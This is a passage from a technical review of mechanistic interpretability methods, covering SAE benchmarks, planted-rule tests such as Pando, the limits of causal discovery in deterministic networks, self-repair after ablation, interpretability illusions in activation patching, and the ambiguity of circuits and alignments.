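Features in language models are often correlated in this way, and some are special cases of others. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger artificial dataset with both patterns. They again found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. SAEs that used matching pursuit, a more flexible procedure, reconstructed the data better by exploiting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

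Researchers can also use known features to test SAE benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs, five types at seven levels of sparsity, on a version of this dataset with 16,384 features. For comparison, it added some deliberately broken SAEs, such as one with random weights, and an oracle that uses 4,096 of the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the oracle first and the broken SAEs last.

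In natural models, *MIB* found that SAE latents were no better than individual neurons for locating variables in a high-level causal model. For one such variable, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the average IIA across Gemma-2's layers was 63% with selected neurons and 51% with selected SAE latents. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the high-level model to learn suitable directions, reached 77%.

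These results are harder to interpret because the high-level model is a guess. *MIB* also looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2, which *MIB* says may have no such variable. In a network with a planted carry variable, a low score would count against the method.

### Recovering a planted rule

The models in *Pando* follow planted rules, and the main test is how well an investigator can predict the models' answers. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios (buying a car, choosing a film and deciding whether a request violates a policy), four rule sizes and three types of explanation.

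Many earlier tests of this kind had a flaw that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a model will state its rule when asked, an investigator who can both question the model and use an interpretability tool may discover the rule, and the tool gets credit even though asking would have been enough.

Zhong and colleagues controlled for what can be learned by asking the model. They trained some models to give only their decision, some to add a correct explanation, and some to add a confident explanation based on entirely different fields. They could then measure how much asking reveals in each case and compare it with what the interpretability tools add.

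For each model, an investigator saw the model's answers to ten of 100 inputs. The investigator consisted of two language models. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from the ten answers, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90 inputs. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.1 saw only the ten answers. In another condition, it also saw how the model continued after the words "yes, because" or "no, because". In each remaining condition, it saw the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten inputs, but not these explanations.

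Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the investigator knows from that input, the ten answers and any explanation. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is 0 and no tool can improve the predictions. If I is 0.02, a tool can raise prediction accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

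The table gives average accuracy on the 90 remaining inputs, in percent. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either side.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
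| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explain themselves correctly, asking them works best. An investigator given misleading explanations does slightly worse than one given none. Without reliable explanations, the two gradient-based tools add roughly 3 to 5 points.

The plain gradient tool measures how strongly each input word affects the margin between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching estimates the same effect more accurately by using a modified backward pass. None of the other three tools gave a reliable improvement. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to show which words score highest at each stage. The SAE tool lists the latents that most affect the decision, with a short description of each, and circuit tracing follows the influence of such features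 through the model.

Tools helped more when fewer answers were available. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching scored about 10 points above the baseline where explanations were absent or misleading. The number of fields in the rule also mattered. The baseline was already right 94% of the time when the rule had one field. With four fields, ten answers can cover at most ten of the tree's 16 endpoints, and every tool scored between 56% and 61%.

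The investigator couldn't work out the full rule in these harder cases, but relevance patching still helped identify the correct fields. For rules with four fields, it raised the F1 score for naming the correct fields from 0.34 to 0.57.

One of Zhong and colleagues' controls makes the accuracy gains look less impressive. They wrote a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. It has no access to the model's internals, but it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. With misleading explanations, it scored almost the same as relevance patching.

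The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the program has the information that the rule is a decision tree. But it shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten answers. Some of the benefit from gradients may come from making up for this shortfall, though gradients identified the correct fields more often than the program did.

A tool might also fail because GPT-5.1 can't interpret its output. To check this, Zhong and colleagues analysed some of the tools' scores directly, using the five fields in the car scenario that have two possible values. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores is explained by which field is being scored, and how much more is explained by whether that field belongs to the planted rule.

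| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Extra variation explained by membership in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 1% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly responded to the names of the fields, whether or not the fields affected the decision. The gradient-ranked SAE scores reflected neither the names nor the effects. Over all ten fields, scores from both gradient tools separated relevant from irrelevant fields with a ROC AUC above 0.79, while SAE scores stayed at about 0.5, which is chance level. The problem was therefore not just that GPT-5.1 misread the SAE output.

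Circuit tracing was not part of the variance analysis, and its result is less certain. Its output was so long that Zhong and colleagues had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it. This may have removed useful information.

Finally, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 25 hours to design a better investigator. It tried 78 variants, including different ways of using SAE features and attention weights. The best one still relied on relevance patching and raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7%. The 1.4-point gain on the other two scenarios was within the margin of error.

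## Is finding a mechanism in a network the same problem as causal discovery?

The two problems are only partly the same. Both involve using graphs and interventions to find what causes what. But a researcher who studies a neural network already has most of the causal structure that a causal discovery algorithm is designed to find. What the researcher lacks is a list of meaningful variables, which the algorithm needs as input.

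### What researchers know in each case

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a language model as a structural causal model (SCM) whose causal graph is its computational graph. The input sets the exogenous variables, and an exact equation determines each activation from earlier ones. The researchers write that the difficulties of causal analysis in a network are "almost the opposite" of those in the real world.

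| | Causal discovery | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Chosen in advance, usually with a clear meaning | A huge number of activations, few with an obvious meaning |
| Connections | Hidden | Fully visible, with exact weights |
| Direction of causation | Often ambiguous | Always forward through the network |
| Unmeasured causes | Possible | None inside the network |
| Noise | In every variable | None after the input |
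| Interventions | Costly and limited | Any activation, set to any value |
| Repeats | The same case rarely recurs | The same input can run again with one change |

A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an attention head and compare the results, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day.

All the edges in the graph of GPT-2 small are visible, so a circuit discovery method identifies which ones matter for a particular behaviour rather than which ones exist. Edges matter to different degrees, and the selection depends on the inputs, the output measure and the cut-off. In a causal discovery benchmark, by contrast, an arrow is either in the true graph or not.

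A complete and correct graph of the activations can also be unhelpful. Imagine a network that reads restaurant reviews, where s records whether the review is positive and t records whether it is about the food. It has two neurons:

- h₁ = s + t
- h₂ = s − t

The output is h₁ + h₂ = (s + t) + (s − t) = 2s, so the network uses s and ignores t. The graph is correct but doesn't show this, because in it s and t both affect both neurons, and both neurons affect the output. Ablating neurons one at a time is more misleading. With h₂ set to zero, the output becomes s + t, so t seems to matter. To see what the network is doing, we have to replace the two neurons with two new variables, (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals s, and (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals t.

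So the hard part is now choosing variables rather than finding edges, and two other fields are closer to that problem than causal discovery is. One is causal representation learning, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Its methods assume that hidden causal variables produced the data through an unknown function, and try to recover those variables, usually without determining their order or scale. This typically requires data from several different interventions on the hidden variables. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them.

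Language models add a further difficulty, because nobody has a list of the true variables to recover. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that what researchers can find in a model depends on how they can interact with it. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

The other field is causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes the variables before looking for them in the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where". In the reverse strategy, "where-then-what", researchers isolate a circuit and then interpret its parts. Researchers have to choose the variables in both strategies, and the usual tests can accept several incompatible choices.

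Researchers also have to choose a level of description. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers because nobody knew how to group neurons into meaningful units, but they said layers were probably too coarse. The level can determine whether a method works. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives the example of neighbouring points on a climate grid, which have nearly identical values. The faithfulness condition can fail among the points within a region and still hold between regions.

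### Why observation fails in a deterministic system

The lack of noise in a network sounds like an advantage, but it breaks methods that rely on observation alone. Consider the chain A → B → C, where A is a coin flip, B copies A and C copies B. All three variables always have the same value, so once we know one of them, the other two can't vary. Each pair is therefore independent given the third:

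- A and C are independent given B.
- B and C are independent given A.
- A and B are independent given C.

The chain implies only the first of these. The other two come from the exact copying, and they violate the faithfulness condition. The PC algorithm therefore deletes at least one true connection. When it tests a pair, it conditions only on variables still connected to one of the two. After two deletions no such variable remains, so it keeps the connection between the last pair it tests. A version that postponed its deletions until it had tested every pair would delete all three connections.

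More data would not help, because the three variables can form a chain in six orders, and with exact copying all six produce the same data. Under ordinary Markov equivalence, we could at least infer that B is in the middle.

Interventions solve the problem easily. If we set B to the opposite of A, C changes and A doesn't, so B causes C and does not cause A. If we change A, both B and C change. If we change A while holding B fixed, C stays the same, so A affects C only through B.

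A single deterministic link can make PC return the wrong graph. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X but Z has noise. Since X determines Y, Y and Z are independent given X, so PC deletes the true connection between Y and Z. It also deletes the connection between X and Z, because they are independent given Y, which leaves Z with no causes.

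Logic gates cause a different failure. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR-type connections, cancelling paths and deterministic relations among the true connections that a pairwise test can miss. In the XOR network from the start of this report, flipping the input a always flips the output, yet a and the output are independent if all four input combinations are equally likely.

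*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews earlier attempts to handle deterministic variables, which either remove those variables from the model or add special tests to detect them. Removing them would not work for a neural network, because every activation is a deterministic function of the input, so only the input would be left.

In real networks, unlike in the copying chain, one neuron rarely determines another completely, so correlations between neurons can still contain useful information. But the full set of activations at one layer of a transformer determines all later activations, so the more activations a method conditions on, the closer it gets to the situation in the chain.

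### Components that take over after an ablation

Interventions can also miss part of a mechanism, because a network can compensate for an ablation. Suppose one path adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup path adds 2.5 only if the main path is removed. Ablating the main path then lowers the score by only 0.5, and ablating the backup alone has no effect. Ablating both lowers the score by 3.

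A step-by-step pruning algorithm such as ACDC could delete the main path and keep the backup. The resulting circuit would score 2.5 out of 3, even though the intact network never uses the backup on this task.

This is consistent with an SCM, because the backup follows the same equation before and after the ablation, and that equation depends on the main path. The main path has a direct effect of 3 when everything else is held fixed, but a total effect of 0.5 when everything downstream is free to respond.

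McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of what the replacement had removed.

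These MLPs also matter for the comparison with causal discovery, because effects partly cancel when one component adds something that a later one removes. Exact cancellation is rare in simulated SCMs because researchers draw the weights at random. A network's weights come from training instead, so researchers have less reason to rule out cancellation there.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the invented case this is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from one word to the next. The model sometimes did better without the head.

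Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Before the final step, a transformer divides its activations by a measure of their overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in score as

Δ = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S′ is the size after the ablation. If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The head seems to matter less than half as much as it really does, although no other component has done anything new. They estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

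According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), heads in the IOI task compensate for ablated name movers in different ways. Backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it. Other heads, which normally lower that name's score, attend less to it and so lower it less.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this hides the name movers. Removing the three main ones lowered GPT-2 small's margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They also proved that a fully idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component for any method that examines components one at a time in the intact network.

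To address this, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This separated the known backups from other heads with a ROC AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. However, it requires knowing the main components first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC AUC fell to 0.40. On a wider set of mechanisms, their ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

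Another option is to intervene in both directions. Suppose that neither path in the invented case contributes anything on a second, contrasting input. There are then four possible runs:

| Input | Value of the main path taken from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal input | 3 |
| Normal | Contrasting input | 2.5 |
| Contrasting | Normal input | 3 |
| Contrasting | Contrasting input | 0 |

Removing the main path's value from the normal run gives an effect of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Inserting it into the contrasting run gives 3 − 0 = 3. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the difference between the two, −2.5 here, is an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. They found that removing and inserting values can rank attention heads very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 on one version of the IOI task in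 GPT-2 medium.

But inserting values can miss components that work only as a pair, because inserting just one of them into the contrasting run does nothing. In GPT-2 small, the heads that detect a repeated name had almost no effect by this measure, because they depend on other heads being active too.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository and found essentially no interactions of this kind in 99 of them. A method could therefore score well on most compiled networks without being able to handle backups.

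### The cost of free interventions

Researchers can set an activation to any value, including values that it never takes on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead them, using a tiny network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

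The first unit stores x, but nothing downstream uses that value. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third contributes to the output.

When the network runs on x = 1, patching in the third unit's value from x = 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. Researchers can also patch a direction, meaning a combination of units, and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. If they patch an equal mix of the first two units, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction seems to carry x as well as the third unit does. However, the patch works by using variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to switch on the second unit, which is otherwise always off.

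Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, some heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this information. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn two directions that carry this information, one in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and one in the residual stream. They then patched in activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured the percentage drop in the model's margin for the right name. A drop of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

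| What they patched | Share of the margin removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% |
| Only the part that nothing reads | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP has a large effect even though the whole MLP has almost none, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that has no influence by itself. The researchers call this an interpretability illusion. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check, and further experiments supported it.

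Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same check to the third unit of the tiny network, which everybody accepts as the right answer, and find that it counts as an illusion too. Removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

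The counterexample depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to full length before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but in the tiny network rescaling removes it, and the output is 5 again. The rescaled check also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it can't tell the two directions apart. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units makes the two directions swap roles. They argue that a real transformer allows no such rotation without mixing separate components.

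Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small too weak to count. Patching the direction in the MLP made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the choice, so one that removes half the margin when patched is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

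The deeper disagreement is over what counts as a discovery. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations, and think a good method should find them. The tiny network's output can be written as x − x + x, so it copies its input in two ways, and the patch isolates one of them. In a structural causal model, the effect of setting a variable is well defined for any value, so the patch correctly shows what the network would do in that state. But it doesn't show what the network does with ordinary text, which is what people usually want to know when they ask for the mechanism.

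Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. The sum is exact in the tiny network, where the misleading direction contributes +4, the difference between the first two units contributes −4, and the third unit contributes +4, for a total of 4.

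They found that the training objective explains most of the excess in language models. DAS usually learns a direction by making the desired answer as likely as possible, which rewards ever larger effects. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and the same happened across 14 models. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

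### Stricter standards for causal claims

Two position papers from 2026 respond to problems like these by keeping the causal framework and asking more of the people who use it. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match each claim to a rung of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. They illustrate the rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association.** Activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be read from the layer, but not that the layer produces it.
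- **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researchers have found the only mechanism, or that it will work on new attacks.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model complied, a given change would have made it refuse.

Researchers can test counterfactuals in a network by rerunning the same prompt with one change, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the answer depends on what else stays fixed. In the invented backup case, removing the main path would have lowered the score by 3 if the backup had stayed idle, and by 0.5 if it had been free to respond. Researchers who claim that the path was necessary need to specify which of these conditions they mean.

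They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure is rough because it depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, and they describe the mismatches only as potential.

Lin and Liu (2026) ask for less in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want authors who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. They also want authors to test or stress each core assumption, or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

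For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

1. The circuit accounts for every causal path.
2. Patching does not switch on a dormant path.
3. The output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

Backup heads violate the first assumption if the circuit omits them, and Makelov and colleagues' example violates the second. Lin and Liu's slogan "Validation is not identification" means that a high faithfulness score does not show whether either assumption holds.

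They report that none of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section on identification assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the rest of a paper had such a section. A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers also found no such section, though six discussed some assumptions informally.

The two papers disagree about how much of causal inference transfers to networks. Lin and Liu take from econometrics only the practice of stating assumptions where others can challenge them, and they explicitly do not adopt its estimation methods or a particular causal framework. Joshi and colleagues also want to use the theory itself, including results about which variables researchers can recover and when an effect will carry over to new data. They add that different uses need different degrees of certainty. Classifying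 inputs requires only recovering the right variables in a mixed-up form, as long as a linear classifier can still separate the classes. Steering a model requires isolating the group of directions that carries a concept, and editing a single fact requires separating the individual variables.

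## Does a trained network have one true causal graph?

A trained network has only one computational graph at a given level of detail, and researchers can read it directly from the architecture and weights. But under current tests, many smaller graphs usually qualify as explanations of the same behaviour, and some of them describe different algorithms.

This is a problem for benchmarks with planted mechanisms, because they normally have one answer per task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that benchmarks built on compiled networks assume each task has a single correct explanation. That assumption is reasonable for the compiled networks themselves, but it is a much stronger one to make about natural networks.

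### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied the question by brute force. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is small enough to list a large share of the possible explanations. They ran four searches:

- Circuits: they listed every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, deleted the rest of the network and ran what remained. A circuit was perfect if it still computed XOR on all the validation data.
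- Interpretations: for each perfect circuit, they worked forward layer by layer and looked for logic gates that fit each neuron. A gate fits if some threshold splits the neuron's activations into the right pattern of 0s and 1s, given the gates they had already assigned to the neurons before it.
- Algorithms: starting from the other end, they wrote out the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation and need at most three layers. There are 56.
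- Alignments: for a given formula, they tried assigning its intermediate gates to different groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%. They dropped any that a broader assignment already covered.

The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The alignment search tested only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula.

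A second XOR network from the same paper helps explain these numbers. It has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of these circuits has 24 interpretations. In 12 of them, one neuron in the first layer is a NAND gate and its neighbour is a NOR gate, and in the other 12 the gates are swapped. Both readings fit because each neuron's activation has roughly three levels, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1, and the neuron computes NAND or NOR depending on which side of the middle level the threshold is placed.

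Interventions settle this particular disagreement. When Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas on the second network, four had perfect alignments, 12 in total. In all 12, the neighbour carries AND or its negation, which rules out reading it as a NOR gate, at least in the intact network.

The four surviving formulas are also more similar than they look. All of them combine AND with OR, and they differ only in where the negations go and whether a step is repeated. None computes XOR the other common way, by detecting (1,0) and (0,1) separately. The alignments still differ in which of two neurons carries OR, but on this network they give nearly the same algorithm.

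The raw counts therefore overstate the disagreement. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra edge also counts as a second perfect circuit. But the interpretation search missed any gate spread over several neurons, so its count is too low.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches on many networks with hidden layers of different widths. Among networks with at least one explanation, widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the searches covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

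Training the network on more tasks reduced the ambiguity. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations for each gate fell as the network was trained on up to four gates at once, then levelled off. A network that has more tasks to perform may have fewer spare neurons, which gives some reason to hope that language models are less ambiguous than their size suggests.

Training networks to a very low error helped less, reducing the number of aligned algorithms slightly. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not come from learning.

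The largest network they tested distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could list circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that work. Each of these can complete any working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

None of these networks is a transformer. The circuit search also checks only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the network fails without it.

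### Rival circuits in a language model

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small, requiring each circuit to work with every other edge carrying zero. Their search adjusted all the edges together and rewarded correct answers, a small circuit, and failure of the rest of the network when the circuit was removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

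For the IOI task, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that always scored the right name higher but shared only 96 edges. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, although the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. On eight other tasks, the two circuits in each pair shared between 5% and 11% of their combined edges.

Chen and colleagues explain this by the way edges' contributions add up. Suppose one edge adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and two others add 2 and 1. The first edge alone has the same effect as the other two together. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, so a huge number of sets have nearly the same total. They prove that rival circuits with little overlap must exist if contributions are approximately additive and the right answer's score is far enough above the alternatives.

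They also argue that the rival circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike the backups behind self-repair. The evidence for this is weaker. Removing the first IOI circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the rest of the network, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. The two circuits are therefore not independent mechanisms, because the second either needs the 96 edges it shares with the first or works only when most other components are inactive.

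The smallest circuit they found raises the same doubt. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. On its own, this circuit gives the right name 86.7% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had found that this head makes the right name less likely in the intact model.

The circuit probably succeeds by counting names, which does not seem to be how the intact model finds the answer. The circuit gives the head content to copy but no information about where to attend, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If the head lowers the score of every name it reads, it will lower the repeated name's score twice, leaving the other name with the higher score. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model also leaves it at least 99.8% accurate.

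Some of the variety comes from the discovery methods. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer, its circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. EAP returned different circuits when they changed the names in the prompts, although the names make no difference to the task.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so they could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

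They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that draws from all four. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, which produced 75 circuits. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

To test whether the differences between circuits mattered, they started with the core edges, which appear in all five conditions. They then added the edges unique to one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the table, overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and gains are in percentage points.

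| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands, so most of the variation comes from rerunning the search. The edges that seem specific to one band help the other bands nearly as much. Their small advantage on their own band was not significant under mean ablation. It also disappeared under zero ablation, although that left the larger models with so little accuracy that there was little to compare.

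Interchange interventions gave the same result. In the four larger models, replacing the final position's activations with those from another prompt produced the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, circuits again transferred well between word-frequency bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

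Keeping only the edges that appear in all five conditions would miss most of the mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, those edges recover only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appear in at least three conditions recover almost all of the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

These tests can also detect a real difference. In the small transformers trained to follow two rules, the edges specific to one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule.

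Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may differ: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs are each sufficient, or the model itself has several independent pathways. Their results support the first two but do not settle the third.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Researchers who start with an algorithm face a further problem, because they also choose how to translate between its variables and the network's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the translation can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

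1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer's activations still identify the input exactly.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

For example, consider a hypothetical XOR network whose hidden layer only copies the inputs a and b. The rest of the network computes XOR in a single step, without an OR or NAND gate. A lookup table can still translate each hidden state into the values those two gates would have on that input. It maps (0,0) to OR = 0 and NAND = 1, and (0,1) to 1 for both.

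Suppose we run the network on (0,0) and want to set "OR" to 1. We need a state that the table lists as "OR" = 1 and "NAND" = 1, so we load (0,1), and the output becomes 1, as it would with real gates. No input gives 0 for both gates, but we can assign that combination to any unused state that leads to an output of 0. Every interchange intervention now succeeds, although the OR gate exists only in the table.

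Sutter and colleagues found that such alignments can be learned in practice. They used small reversible neural networks as translations and tried to align Pythia models with an IOI algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With an eight-layer translation, IIA was nearly perfect for Pythia-410M before and throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. When they allowed only rotations, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

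The theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists. On a task that compares two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose only intermediate step copies the first object. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of translation, probably because their reversible networks were too small.

Several restrictions make a successful alignment meaningful again. One is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are too simple to hold an arbitrary lookup table. But linear maps can miss real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two.

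Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. With a slightly more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Some translations should be allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. Researchers could not match groups of its neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they found the steps after applying a rotation. The paper therefore defines what a network implements relative to the translations researchers allow, so a claim about a network's algorithm is incomplete unless it states which translations are allowed.

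Testing on new material is another useful restriction. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible translation failed on the new names, much as a lookup table would. They conclude that generalisation should be central to judging an alignment, but they have no principled rule for how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

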